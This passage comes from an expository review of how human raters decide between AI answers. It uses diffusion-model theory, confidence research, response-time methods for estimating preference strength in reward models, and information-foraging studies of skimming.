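The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Malhotra and colleagues deliberately made the evidence in the hard trials useless, which makes the best boundary fall steeply over time. In the pigeon task, even weak evidence was useful, and Kalburge and colleagues suspect that participants had little reason to fine-tune their boundaries because a wide range of them earned nearly the same reward. Participants in that task could also see a running total of the evidence on the screen, which raters cannot.

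Experienced raters who work against a task timer on many nearly tied pairs meet several of the conditions that favour falling boundaries, so it is reasonable to guess that their boundaries fall. This is only a guess because people in most of these experiments decided within a few seconds. The closest laboratory work to slow deliberation is probably a set of older studies in which people bought pieces of information one at a time, at a rising price. *Of monkeys and men* reports that the participants lowered their standard as they went, roughly as theory prescribes.

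### A test for rating teams

If the boundary falls over time, late picks should be less accurate than early ones, even when items are equally hard. The odds that a pick is right are still exp(2bv) to 1, where b is now the boundary's height at the moment of the pick. Suppose Ana's boundary falls in a straight line from 1.5 to 0.5 over four minutes. On items with a drift rate of 1, she will be right 92% of the time if she decides after one minute, 88% after two and 73% after four. With a constant boundary, all three figures would be the same.

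To check this, a team needs many raters to judge items with known answers, in random order and without a time limit. It can then compare quick and slow picks on the same item. Comparing one rater's quick and slow picks on an item would be better still, but raters may remember the item, so the repeat should be a disguised version, such as the same kind of planted error in a different text. A regression can estimate how the odds of a correct pick change with response time, with separate terms for the rater, the item and the position in the shift. If accuracy falls from 88% among quick picks to 73% among slow ones, about 105 picks in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the fall. A fall to 82% would need about 550 in each group for the same chance.

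Several other things produce slow, inaccurate picks:

- **Hard items.** Comparing picks on the same item removes any difficulty that all raters share. It can't remove private difficulty. A rater who is weak in chemistry will be slow and often wrong on chemistry items even with a constant boundary.
- **Fatigue.** If Ana's drift rate halves by the end of her shift, her accuracy drops from 88% to 73% and her decision time rises from 46 to 55 seconds, with her boundary still at 1. Random order and the term for position in the shift help here. Malhotra and colleagues made a similar check and found no clear change between the first and second halves of their experiment.
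- **Interruptions.** A phone call adds time without adding evidence. If the rater remembers everything, it only moves ordinary picks into the slow group, which makes a real fall harder to see. If the rater forgets what they had read, it makes slow picks worse.
- **Running out of text.** A rater who has read everything must answer with whatever evidence they have. In the log this looks just like a falling boundary. The team can tell them apart by varying the length of the answers, because the drop in accuracy should then follow the end of the text and not the clock.

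A team could test this more cleanly by adapting Malhotra and colleagues' method. It would give raters a series of short fact-checks on two answers, each check having a 70% chance of favouring the better answer, and let them stop whenever they like. Regressing each decision to stop or continue on the net evidence and the number of checks seen would show whether raters settle for less evidence as the series goes on. Hard items couldn't explain such a result, because the team would know exactly what evidence each rater had seen, but forgetting the early checks might. The team would still need the comparison on real items to learn whether this happens in ordinary work, because reading two long answers is a different activity from counting fact-checks.

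## What fast errors and slow errors say about confidence

With a constant boundary and no starting bias toward either option, the simple diffusion model predicts that errors and correct answers take equally long on average for a given item. If a rater's boundary falls over time, errors take longer on average. In real data, errors are sometimes slower than correct answers and sometimes faster, and the direction can help identify their cause.

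### Hard items and head starts

Ratcliff and Rouder explain slow errors with an example. Suppose a person answers two groups of items, taking 400 milliseconds on the easier ones, with 95% accuracy, and 600 milliseconds on the harder ones, with 80% accuracy. Within each group, errors and correct answers take equally long. But if the groups are the same size, four errors in five come from the harder items, so errors average 560 milliseconds overall and correct answers 491. In the full model, variation in the drift rate between repeats of the same item also makes errors slower than correct answers.

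A rating batch mixes easy and hard items. If half of Ana's items are clear (v = 1) and half are close (v = 0.25), her wrong picks take 0.93 minutes on average and her right ones 0.85. If she doubles her boundary to 2, the averages rise to 3.6 and 2.7 minutes. A careful rater makes few errors on clear items, so nearly all of her errors come from the close ones, which take longer.

Fast errors can occur when a rater starts out leaning towards one answer. Suppose every item has a drift rate of 1, and Ana, with her boundary at 1, starts halfway to the boundary for the longer answer. She is right 97% of the time when the longer answer is better, but only 64% of the time when the shorter one is better, and her errors on those items are quick because the wrong boundary is close. If each case makes up half the batch, her errors average 28 seconds and her correct picks 39. More than nine in ten of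 her errors fall on items where the shorter answer is better.

The same person can make fast errors on easy items and slow errors on hard ones. In one of Ratcliff and Rouder's experiments, three students each judged the brightness of about 8,000 squares of black and white pixels, with instructions to be fast in some blocks and accurate in others. When one student was trying to be accurate, correct answers to very easy squares took about 450 milliseconds and errors took 350 to 400. On harder squares, correct answers took 750 to 850 milliseconds and errors took 900 to 1,000.

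A rating team needs many wrong picks to compare the average times of correct and wrong picks on equally hard items. Ana made 176 correct picks and 24 wrong ones, so chance alone could put her two averages 15 seconds apart.

### When fast errors are guesses

Some fast errors may instead be guesses, as Ollman proposed. Yellott found a way to estimate how long the other answers take. Vandierendonck (2021), in *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present*, gives the formula, which in the notation used here is

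Mean time of real decisions = (P · R − (1 − P) · E) / (2P − 1),

where P is the proportion correct, R is the mean response time of right answers and E that of wrong ones. Guesses between two options are right as often as they are wrong, so subtracting the time spent on wrong answers from the time spent on right ones cancels the guesses out. The original account treats real decisions as always correct. The formula also works if some of them are wrong, provided that these take as long on average as the right ones.

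Suppose Ana guesses on 40 of 200 items, taking six seconds each time, and judges the other 160 as usual, with 88% accuracy and a mean response time of 1.26 minutes. The log would contain about 161 right answers averaging 1.12 minutes and 39 wrong ones averaging 0.67 minutes. Her overall mean would be only 1.03 minutes, but the formula recovers the 1.26-minute mean for the items she judged.

In Yellott's experiments, changing the response deadline changed accuracy and average response times but barely changed this estimate, as expected if a deadline only affects how often people guess. But the account also implies that accuracy rises in a straight line with average response time, which Vandierendonck says is true over part of the range at best. When he simulated people who trade speed for accuracy by moving their boundary, the estimate changed with the boundary.

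Slow errors also distort the formula's result. For a careful rater (b = 2) who never guesses and whose items are half clear and half close, the formula would give 2.5 minutes instead of the true 2.8. It is most useful when a histogram of response times shows a separate cluster of very quick answers.

A team can often distinguish guesses from a head start by checking which answers the quickest picks favour. Blind guesses should be right about half the time on any kind of item. With a head start for the longer answer, nearly all the quickest picks go to that answer, so they are mostly right when it is better and mostly wrong otherwise. A rater who clicks on the longer answer without reading would produce the same pattern, so the team should also check whether there was time to read even the opening paragraphs.

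### What confidence is based on

Raters may have some sense of which of their picks are more likely to be wrong. In the simple diffusion model, that sense can come from elapsed time, since slow decisions in a mixed batch are more often about close items. It can't come from the running total, because the total always stands at b in favour of the chosen answer when the rater decides.

Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014), in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, tested whether people use time in this way. Six people watched moving dots and reported both the direction and their confidence with a single eye movement. They looked at one of two bars to show the direction, and further to the right along it the more confident they were. They were less confident when they took longer to respond to motion of the same strength, and more confident when the motion was stronger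 but the response time was the same. When they made errors, they were more confident in the fast ones than in the slow ones.

These correlations could still arise if slow decisions were less accurate. In a second experiment with five people, Kiani and colleagues therefore replayed the preceding frames in reverse for 160 milliseconds on half of the hardest trials, to cancel some of the evidence. Decisions took 223 milliseconds longer on average. Accuracy dipped slightly, but the change was not statistically detectable. The pooled data were sufficient to detect a change of 4.5 percentage points. Confidence fell in four of the five people, by more than the dip in accuracy would explain.

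This is good evidence that time itself lowers confidence in quick perceptual decisions. Kiani and colleagues say it is unclear whether the same is true of more complex decisions made over longer periods. If time does lower confidence in those decisions, an interruption or a slow page could make a rater doubt a good choice.

People might also be less confident in slow decisions without keeping track of time. *The samplr package* (Castillo, Li and Sanborn, 2026) describes a model in which a person samples evidence until one option leads by a fixed number of samples, and confidence is the share of samples that support the choice. If the required lead is five, a fast decision that ends 5 to 0 gives 100% confidence, while a slow one that ends 15 to 10 gives 60%. In the paper's simulations, errors tend to come from long, evenly balanced sampling, so confidence in them is lower. The model seems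 to fit a rater who counts points for and against each answer, but the paper presents simulations and no new test on people.

In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision in the parietal cortex*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) recorded neurons in monkeys that were judging moving dots. Shortly before a monkey reported its choice, the neurons' activity already carried information about whether the choice was correct. Zylberberg and Shadlen show that this information would produce the confidence patterns that researchers see in people.

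Pleskac and Busemeyer proposed in 2010 that people keep accumulating evidence after they choose, and base their confidence on the final total. Suppose Ana picks an answer at b = 1 and reads for another half minute. On a clear item, her total will average 1.5 in favour of her pick if she was right and 0.5 if she was wrong. On a close item the averages are 1.13 and 0.88, so extra reading helps her less in spotting a mistake. *Post choice information integration* (2015) reports three experiments that support this idea. Changing what people could see after they chose affected how well their confidence separated right choices from wrong ones.

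The two accounts make opposite predictions about errors on easy items. If evidence keeps arriving after the choice, it should quickly undermine a mistake on an easy item, so people should be least confident in those errors. In Kiani and colleagues' experiment, five of the six participants were more confident in their errors when the motion was stronger. But participants reported choice and confidence at the same time, and Kiani and colleagues expect that asking for confidence afterwards could weaken or reverse the pattern.

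The timing of the confidence question is therefore a design choice in a rating form. If both answers stay on the screen during that question, raters can keep checking them, and their confidence should be a better guide to accuracy. Some raters will then want to change their pick, so the form should allow this and record both the original and the revised pick.

### Why slower can mean less sure or more sure

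Confidence usually falls as response time rises, yet people who take longer because someone told them to be careful tend to be more confident. The diffusion model explains both patterns because the extra time has a different cause in each case. In the earlier batch of half clear and half close items, when Ana's boundary is 1, she is right on 75% of the picks she makes after one minute and 67% of those she makes after four. When her boundary is 2, she is right on 90% and 82%.

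When a rater's boundary stays the same, a longer response time suggests a closer item. With a higher boundary, the rater takes longer because they gather more evidence, so Ana's four-minute picks at the higher boundary are more accurate than her one-minute picks at the lower boundary. A team can therefore use response time as a rough guide to which of one rater's picks are doubtful, as long as the instructions stay the same, but it can't conclude that a slow rater is less reliable than a fast one.

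### Asking for confidence changes the judgment

Asking people to rate their confidence after a choice also affects the choice itself. *Confidence ratings increase response thresholds in decision making* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 28 people each. In the first, people judged whether orange or blue filled more of a rectangle, and in the second they judged which of two circles held more dots. Everyone saw four lists of 100 pictures. On two of the lists, they rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each choice. On the other two, they instead pressed whichever number the screen highlighted, so both conditions required a second key press.

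| Task | Accuracy without ratings | Accuracy with ratings | Median time without ratings | Median time with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour areas | 79% | 82% | 1.52 s | 1.74 s |
| Numbers of dots | 85% | 87% | 0.94 s | 1.06 s |

Li and colleagues fitted a diffusion model and found that the boundaries were further apart in the lists with confidence ratings, but they detected no change in drift rate or non-decision time. They conclude that asking for a confidence rating reminds people they might be wrong and so makes them more cautious. If it had distracted people from the main task instead, the drift rate should have fallen or the non-decision time risen.

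Confidence ratings also made people slower in other studies, but did not always make them more accurate. Lei and colleagues, and Bonder and Gopher, found that accuracy rose, while two studies by Baranski and Petrusic found no clear gain. Li and colleagues suggest that people in at least one of the Baranski and Petrusic studies may have tired, because it had more trials. All of these studies used simple perceptual tasks, so the size of any effect on people who rate long text is unknown. If Ana's response time rose by 14%, as in the colour task, and only because of a higher boundary, her accuracy would rise from 88% to 91%.

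A team that adds a confidence question halfway through a project should expect response times to shift, and perhaps accuracy too, so it can't directly compare figures from before and after the change. Asking the question in a random half of the blocks would measure the effect. However, Bonder and Gopher found that the gain in accuracy carried over to a later task without ratings, so the blocks without the question may also benefit. Comparing separate groups of raters, one with the question and one without, avoids this carryover.

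### Reading fast and slow picks in a log

The table covers items with known answers. "Fast" and "slow" mean relative to the same rater's usual time on texts of similar length.

| Pick | Likely causes | Checks that help to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and wrong | A guess; a head start, for instance towards longer answers; a fluent false claim | Compare the time with the least anyone would need to read the text. See whether the errors cluster where the shorter answer is better. See whether raters who read for longer make the same mistake. |
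| Fast and right | A clear item; an able rater; a lucky guess; an item the rater has seen before | Check the rater's accuracy on all equally fast picks, since guesses will be near 50%. Check how fast others were on the item, and look for repeats. |
| Slow and wrong | A close item; a subject the rater doesn't know; a falling boundary; fatigue; an interruption | Compare other raters on the same item, and the same rater on other subjects. Check the position in the shift and the log of window switches. |
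| Slow and right | A careful rater; a close item; a break | See whether the rater is slow on everything or only on this item. Check the log of window switches. |

Confidence ratings can help distinguish the errors in the first row, because someone who guessed usually knows it, whereas someone misled by a fluent false claim may feel quite sure.

A cleaning rule that drops every fast pick would remove good work along with the guesses, including picks that may have been fast because the rater had a strong preference. For a rater with a boundary of 2, dropping every decision longer than four minutes would remove 7% of the clear items and 34% of the close ones. A reward model trained on the remaining picks would have too few close comparisons to learn from, and the most careful raters would lose the most picks.

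It is safer to drop fast picks only where accuracy is at chance, and slow picks only where the log shows that the rater was away. The same applies when cleaning data for a model fit.

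## Using response times to estimate how strongly a rater prefers an answer

If the drift rate reflects how much better a rater finds one answer than the other, quick choices tend to come from strong preferences. Response times, which reward-model training usually ignores, could then help measure preference strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) explains why preference strength matters. An AI system may have to choose between a safe action and one that usually turns out better but is occasionally catastrophic. If people only slightly prefer the better outcome, the system should choose the safe action, but a strong preference might justify the risk.

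Several methods estimate preference strength from response times, and they do well in simulations and on some simple choices. But Kaufmann and colleagues found that response times were no more useful than random numbers on real ratings of AI-written text.

### Dividing the average pick by the average time

Suppose many raters with the same drift rate and boundary compare the same two answers. Code each pick as +1 for A and −1 for B. The average pick is then tanh(bv), and the mean decision time is (b/v)·tanh(bv). Dividing one by the other cancels the tanh:

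Average pick / mean decision time = v/b.

The table applies this to four pairs of answers, with a boundary of 1.

| Drift rate | Picks for the better answer | Average pick | Mean decision time | Average pick per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.24 | 59 s | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 | 55 s | 0.5 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 29 s | 2 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 15 s | 4 |

Picks alone barely distinguish the last two pairs, because nearly everyone agrees on both. Twenty raters would all agree 70% of the time on the third pair and 99% of the time on the fourth. To have an 80% chance of telling these pairs apart, a team would need about 450 raters per pair if it used only picks, but about 20 if it used only decision times. Picks are much more informative for the first two pairs, where the team would need about 290 raters per pair with picks and 3,000 with decision times.

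The ratio gives v/b, so a cautious rater's preferences look weaker than they are, whereas Bradley–Terry scores exaggerate them.

The ratio also requires decision time alone, which is a serious problem if reading counts as non-decision time. Suppose raters need three minutes to read a pair with a drift rate of 2, and half a minute to read another with a drift rate of 0.5. If nobody subtracts the reading time, the ratios are 0.28 and 0.32, so the preference that is four times as strong looks slightly weaker. Even with texts of equal length, raters read at different speeds. If reading times have a standard deviation of one minute, distinguishing the last two pairs in the table takes about 310 raters per pair instead of 20.

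### How people interpret hesitation

People already use response times to infer each other's preferences. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a friend who immediately chooses a movie over hiking but hesitates before choosing it over a museum. Her choices alone don't show whether she prefers museums or hiking, but her hesitation suggests that she prefers museums.

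In experiments, participants inferred a stronger preference when someone chose faster. They also used response times to predict choices between options they had not seen compared, and took into account whether the person was feeling cautious or careless. Caution matters because, in the diffusion model, a more cautious person has a higher boundary b. The most likely drift rate for a single pick after decision time t is b/t. With t in minutes, a half-minute decision suggests a drift rate of 2 for someone with a boundary of 1, and 4 for someone with a boundary of 2.

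Gates and colleagues cite many studies that support these inferences, in which people chose faster when their preferences were stronger. The studies covered food, gambles, money now or later, and choices that affect other people. The paper also describes an experiment by Frydman and Krajbich in which participants had private information and saw what others had chosen. When those choices were wrong, participants who also saw how long the others had taken were more likely to trust their own information.

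Inferring the strength of a preference from response times may fail when people know someone is timing them. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people in strategic settings such as bargaining may change their speed to influence an observer. Raters might do the same if they learned that quick choices count for more.

### Methods that learn from choices and times

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* brought the ratio into machine learning in 2024. A preference bandit is a program that chooses which pair to show a person next, to find their favourite option within a limited time. The method divides the average choice by the average decision time for each pair, then fits a linear regression to the ratios. It assumes that the value of an option is a weighted sum of known features, and that the person's boundary and non-decision time are constant. In simulations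 based on three real data sets, the method misidentified the best option less often than one that used only choices. Response times helped most when preferences were strong, and didn't make the results worse when preferences were weak.

That approach needs repeated judgments of the same pairs, while reward-model data often contain only one judgment per pair. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) avoids this requirement and allows complex reward functions such as neural networks. With the boundary set to 1, the ratio suggests choosing the score difference r that minimises the average of

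(Y − r·t)²,

where Y is the pick, coded ±1, and t is the average decision time for that pair. But nobody knows t for a pair that one person judged once, and an error in estimating it carries straight over to r. The paper therefore minimises the average of

(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²,

where T is the time the rater actually took and r₀ is a rough first estimate of r, for example from choices alone. If r₀ is correct, the terms containing t cancel at r = r₀ and leave Y − r·T, so the error in t does no harm. If r₀ is slightly wrong, the harm is small. Suppose the true score difference is 2 and the estimate of t is 20% too high. The first formula gives 1.67. The second gives 1.97, even if the first estimate was only 1.8.

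For linear reward functions, the paper proves that the error of estimates made from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards, while the new method's error grows much more slowly. The new method also did better in experiments with synthetic data and with preferences between images, but it assumes that everyone shares one reward function. The paper also notes that researchers often treat non-decision time as constant for images, but that it may depend on the text in language tasks.

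### Anonymous raters who disagree

Echenique and colleagues drop the assumption that everyone shares one reward function. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A with a drift rate of 1 and 40% prefer B with a drift rate of −3, all with a boundary of 1. Raters pick A 53% of the time, although the average drift rate is −0.6, which favours B. A reward model trained only on the picks would rank A above B, however much data it had. The difference in strength is visible in the response times, which average 46 seconds in the first group and 20 seconds in the second.

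Their 2026 method estimates the average drift rate from one pick per anonymous rater. It multiplies each pick (±1) by a weight that depends on the decision time, then takes the average. For a boundary of 1, their formula gives these weights:

| Decision time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 9.0 |
| 15 seconds | 3.0 |
| 30 seconds | 1.0 |
| 1 minute | 0.16 |
| 2 minutes | 0.004 |

They prove that no other smooth weighting of this kind gives the right average for every drift rate. So if the picks follow the diffusion model, the method has to rely heavily on the fastest ones, which in a rating log are also the most likely to be guesses. A rater who clicks on the longer answer after six seconds would count as much as 58 raters who each took a minute.

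The method also estimates the boundary b from the same data. It averages exp(−λT) over the decisions, using a large number λ. This average depends mainly on the fastest decisions, and its logarithm is roughly a constant minus b√(2λ). Repeating the calculation with 4λ and subtracting the second logarithm from the first removes the constant and leaves b√(2λ), which gives b. Guesses can distort this estimate too.

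In its tests, none of which used ratings of AI text, the method did as well as a version that was given the boundary. Estimates from choices alone remained biased and stopped improving as the data grew.

The method depends most on the assumption that all raters share one boundary. Suppose the 40% who prefer B have a drift rate of only −1 but half the boundary of the others. The true average is now +0.2, in favour of A. If the method uses a boundary of 1 for everyone, it will estimate the minority's drift rate at about −3.1 and the overall average at −0.6, so it will wrongly favour B. The minority answer quickly partly because they are less careful, but the method attributes all of their speed to strong preference. A simple count of the picks would correctly favour A, with 64%. Echenique and colleagues propose adjustments for unequal boundaries, but a developer who keeps no rater identities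 can't easily check whether they are needed.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) presents a method meant to learn each new person's preferences instead of the average. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, takes a few examples of the person's choices and predicts the next one without retraining. Like the bandit method, this method assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features.

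The paper proves that its transformer, if given only choices, will keep mispredicting some new people even with unlimited examples. The average choice hardly changes once a preference is strong, so moderate and very strong preferences look almost the same, and the network can't recover the difference. Adding response times solves this problem in theory, and it improved predictions on both synthetic data and records of human decisions.

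The paper calls it "fundamentally impossible" to learn new people's preferences from choices alone, but its proof covers only a simplified single-layer network. Under the same assumptions, ordinary logistic regression would recover a new person's preferences from enough varied choices. Response times could still reduce the number of examples needed, which matters if each person supplies only a few.

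### The test on real ratings

Kaufmann and colleagues make a much weaker assumption, that a rater's quicker picks tend to reflect stronger preferences than their slower picks on similar items. Their method, ResponseRank, ranks comparisons by response time within groups, such as one rater's judgments of texts of similar length, and doesn't use the diffusion model. It then trains the reward model to score the preferred answer higher in each comparison, and by a larger margin in the quicker ones. A comparison that is alone in its group gets ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

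When simulated raters followed its assumptions, the method matched the accuracy of Bradley–Terry training using 61% to 83% as many comparisons, across three kinds of simulated data. With the full data, it raised accuracy from 77.7% to 82.1% when response times had no random noise, but only from 76.3% to 77.7% when a diffusion process generated the times.

The real ratings came from MultiPref, a data set of 10,461 comparisons, each with a prompt and two AI answers. Four of its 227 annotators judged each comparison, and two of the four had a graduate degree in the relevant field. The researchers removed comparisons with very long answers, set 2,000 aside for testing, and trained on one randomly chosen judgment for each of the rest, ignoring ties. They repeated this 30 times with different random splits.

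They then scored the trained models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models.

| Information about preference strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random numbers | 47.7% |
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| The annotator's own label, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Using response times raised accuracy on the held-out MultiPref comparisons from 70.9% to 72.4%, but using random numbers instead raised it to 72.2%, and the difference between the two is well within the margin of error. Kaufmann and colleagues think that ranking comparisons, even at random, helps prevent overfitting to the training data. The gain is therefore weak evidence that response times show how strongly a rater prefers an answer.

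The result for agreement shows that ResponseRank can use a good measure of preference strength. But the comparison with response time is uneven, because agreement draws on the judgments of four people and response time on only one.

Correlations in the data help explain the failure. For the typical annotator, response time had a correlation of +0.47 with text length and −0.08 with consensus, the researchers' stand-in for preference strength. As the theory predicts, quicker picks went with more agreement, but this correlation weakened to −0.05 among texts of similar length. Longer texts took more time and produced slightly less agreement, which accounts for part of the original correlation.

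A correlation of −0.08 means that the quicker of two picks by the same annotator has the stronger consensus only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Controlling for text length lowers this to about 52%.

A single response time would be a weak signal of preference strength even if the diffusion model were exactly right. If Ana judges a clear pair (v = 1) and a close pair (v = 0.25) with a boundary of 1, she will be quicker on the clear one only about 58% of the time. Consensus is also an imperfect measure of strength, because four judgments are few and an annotator can feel strongly about an answer that others dislike. Response time and preference strength could therefore be related despite the low correlations, but the correlations do show that the response times in MultiPref are too noisy for this kind of training.

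### What a fair test would need

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotation form may be to blame. Annotators also had to judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, say how strong their preference was, and justify their choices. The recorded time covered all of this, so someone who decided at once but wrote a long explanation would look undecided. This is plausible, but they could not test it because the data set has no separate time for the choice. Even with a simpler form, reading time and differences in caution could have hidden the signal. Kaufmann and colleagues also mention that annotators may skim or skip parts of longer texts.

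They recommend trying response times on data from simpler forms, such as a forced choice between two answers. A rating team could collect such data as follows:

- **Stop the clock at the pick.** The first screen should ask only which answer is better. Questions about strength, separate qualities and reasons can follow on later screens, each with its own clock.
- **Measure reading separately.** Raters could read each answer on its own screen and press a button to continue, then see both answers together and choose. The time on the last screen would be closer to decision time, although many raters will have formed a view while reading. The team should therefore analyse the total time as well.
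- **Start with short answers of similar length.** If response times don't predict preference strength there, they are unlikely to do so for long answers.
- **Keep a code for each rater.** The code need not reveal who the rater is, but it lets the team compare each rater's quick picks with the same rater's slow ones.
- **Measure strength in another way.** The team could ask other raters to judge the same pairs, or ask the same rater again some days later and see whether the pick changes.

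If picks were independent, about 3,100 would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as −0.05. Picks by the same rater are not independent, so the team should plan for more. A detectable correlation may still be too weak to improve a reward model, so the team should also train models and compare them on new data. One comparison model should use random numbers in place of response times, as in the MultiPref test. Another should use text length, because response times might appear to work only because longer texts take longer to read.

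## Predicting when a reader leaves a text

A rater who stops reading one answer hasn't necessarily made a choice. They may know roughly how good answer A is and want to see answer B. The diffusion model predicts when the rater will choose, but it treats everything on the screen as one stream of evidence, so it can't predict which parts the rater will leave unread. To predict that, psychologists have borrowed foraging theory from biologists who study how animals look for food.

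In *Information foraging*, Pirolli and Card (1999) treat people who look for information as foragers. They assume that people try to gain valuable information as fast as possible, and that its value depends on the task. Information, like food, comes in clusters, which biologists call patches. For a reader, a patch might be a document, a page or a paragraph. After each sentence, the reader can stay in the patch or move to the next patch.

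### The best moment to leave

A bird finds berries more and more slowly as it empties a bush. If it stays too long, it wastes time on the last few berries, and if it leaves too soon, it spends too much of the day flying. Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, from 1976, gives the best moment to leave. The bird should go when its current rate of gain falls to the average rate it can get from the whole habitat, including the time spent travelling. For identical patches, Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, write this as

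F′(t) = F(t) / (T + t),

where F(t) is the total gain after time t in a patch, F′(t) is the current rate of gain, and T is the travel time to the next patch.

Suppose a rater who has read a text for t minutes has gained a share 1 − exp(−0.5t) of its useful information, and reaching the next text takes one minute. After 1.7 minutes, they have 58% of the information and are gaining 21% of the total per minute. Their average over the whole 2.7-minute cycle is also 21% per minute, so they should leave. If reaching the next text takes four minutes, the best average drops to 11% per minute, and they should stay for 3.0 minutes and collect 78%.

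In the model by Much and colleagues, test-takers will not tolerate progress below a minimum rate. The theorem also sets that minimum, at the rate the person could achieve elsewhere.

The table also includes texts padded to twice the length. They contain the same information, but the reader needs twice as long to collect any given share of it.

| Texts in the batch | Minutes to reach the next text | Leave after | Share of information gained |
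|---|---|---|---|
| All concise | 1 | 1.7 min | 58% |
| All concise | 4 | 3.0 min | 78% |
| All padded | 1 | 2.5 min | 47% |
| Half of each: concise texts | 1 | 2.1 min | 66% |
| Half of each: padded texts | 1 | 1.5 min | 31% |

When every text is padded, readers should stay longer than they would with concise ones. But when padded and concise texts are mixed, readers should leave the padded ones sooner, because they can soon reach a better one. Calcagno and colleagues prove the general result that improving one kind of patch shortens the best stay in every other kind. If all the texts became half as informative, the best leaving time wouldn't change, because both sides of the equation would halve.

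These times are only rough forecasts. In the first row, the best time to leave is 1.7 minutes, but a reader who leaves after one or three minutes still gains information at more than 90% of the best rate. Readers would therefore have little reason to find the exact optimum, and a rating team would have trouble detecting whether they had.

Some assumptions of the marginal value theorem also fit birds better than raters. According to *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory*, the theorem assumes that the forager has complete information and that its leaving time doesn't depend on what it has found in the patch. A rater doesn't know beforehand how informative an answer will be and has to judge that while reading. What they learn from one text may also help with later ones, for example if the same kind of error recurs. *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem* extends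 the approach to such cases by assigning a value to knowledge, as the theorem does to reward.

The theorem applies more naturally to leaving one item for the next than to switching between two answers within an item. The bird can add up berries from different bushes, but half the information about answer A is of little use to a rater who knows nothing about answer B. Both answers also stay on the screen, so the rater can switch between them in a second or two and come back later.

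### Dividing time among several texts

In 2007, Reader and Payne asked people to learn about the human heart from four online texts of about 1,500 words each. The easiest came from a children's book and the hardest from a medical textbook, but participants could judge a text's difficulty only from its content. They had either 7 or 15 minutes, too little to read all four thoroughly.

Reader and Payne looked for two strategies. People who *sample* look briefly at all the texts, compare them, and then pick the best to study properly. People who *satisfice* keep reading a text for as long as it seems good enough, without comparing it with the others. Satisficing was much more common. It still led to sensible choices, since people who already knew more about the heart spent more of their time on the harder texts.

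In a second experiment, each text came with an outline. Sampling became the most common strategy, but participants learned no more than before. People seem to compare texts first when they can judge them with little effort, and otherwise find out how good a text is by reading it.

Wilkinson, Reader and Payne (2012) followed this up in *Adaptive browsing* with 64 students, who had four or eight texts on the heart. Students with 15 minutes spent a larger share of their time on the easier texts than students who had to read for at least 30. In a second experiment, students preparing for a harder test moved towards the harder texts. Satisficing was again the most common strategy, in the sense that people's longest visit to a text was usually their first. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, though, because in the 2007 study the group with more time favoured the easiest text.

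Students who could choose when to stop had to read for 30 minutes and could continue for up to 15 more. Half of this group had eight texts, which would have taken at least 45 minutes to read once at a normal speed. On average they stopped after 31.2 minutes. If they were weighing up rates of gain, the alternative they had in mind was probably leaving the laboratory rather than reading another text about the heart. Raters also have alternatives outside the batch, such as other paid tasks, and the team usually doesn't know what these are worth.

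None of this shows that people leave at the moment the theorem prescribes, since satisficing is compatible with any threshold and the theorem requires a particular one. Payne, Duggan and Neth (2007) came closer to testing the threshold in *Discretionary task interleaving*, where participants chose how to divide their time between two word tasks. Participants gave more time to the more productive task, but they also waited longer before giving up on the poorer one. Under the theorem they should have left both at the same rate of success, so the longer wait suggests that they stayed with the poorer task too long.

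### Where skimmers look

The same idea may explain how people move through a single text. In *Text Skimming*, Duggan and Payne (2009) gave students two magazine articles, on hypnosis and attention-deficit disorder, each just over 3,000 words long and divided into 11 pages with headings. Students who had to skim got a little over five minutes per article. Reading every word in that time would have required 600 words a minute, more than twice the normal speed.

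In the first experiment, 31 of 32 students went through the pages in order, apart from return visits, and they spent the most time on the early ones. On average they reached nine of the 11 pages. This looks like satisficing with each page as a patch, but students who read half of an article at normal speed also spent more time on their early pages, so some of the pattern may come from people running out of time.

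The second experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 new students and produced usable data for 28. Skimmers spent more time per word on paragraphs near the top of a page than on those lower down, and more on the first half of each paragraph than on the second. The difference between halves is harder to attribute to running out of time, because it appeared in all three paragraph positions that Duggan and Payne analysed. Skimmers also tended to glance over a whole page before they started reading, so they were not simply reading from the top until they lost interest.

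In *Skim reading by satisficing*, Duggan and Payne (2011) further analysed their earlier eye-movement data and found that readers directed their attention to the most important information, which helped them on a later memory test. They propose that skimmers read until the rate of information gain drops below a threshold, then skip to the next section, perhaps after some scanning.

A fixed habit of reading only the beginnings of paragraphs would produce much the same eye movements as monitoring information gain. It would also favour important information, since writers tend to put that first. Moving the important sentences to the ends of some paragraphs could separate the two explanations. A reader who monitors information gain would quickly leave a paragraph with a weak opening, but a reader following a habit would read the same amount of each paragraph. Duggan and Payne also concede that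 they don't know how readers measure information gain or what readers treat as a patch.

### What preference raters leave unread

Those students were studying for a test, and most had too little time. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded what people read while doing a rating task at their own pace. Its data set, PreferRead, covers 1,000 comparisons between AI answers, each judged by three raters. The 300 raters came from the crowdwork platform Prolific and each received $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons. The text was blurred, and raters uncovered it by moving the mouse along the words, so the researchers could record what each person read and for how long.

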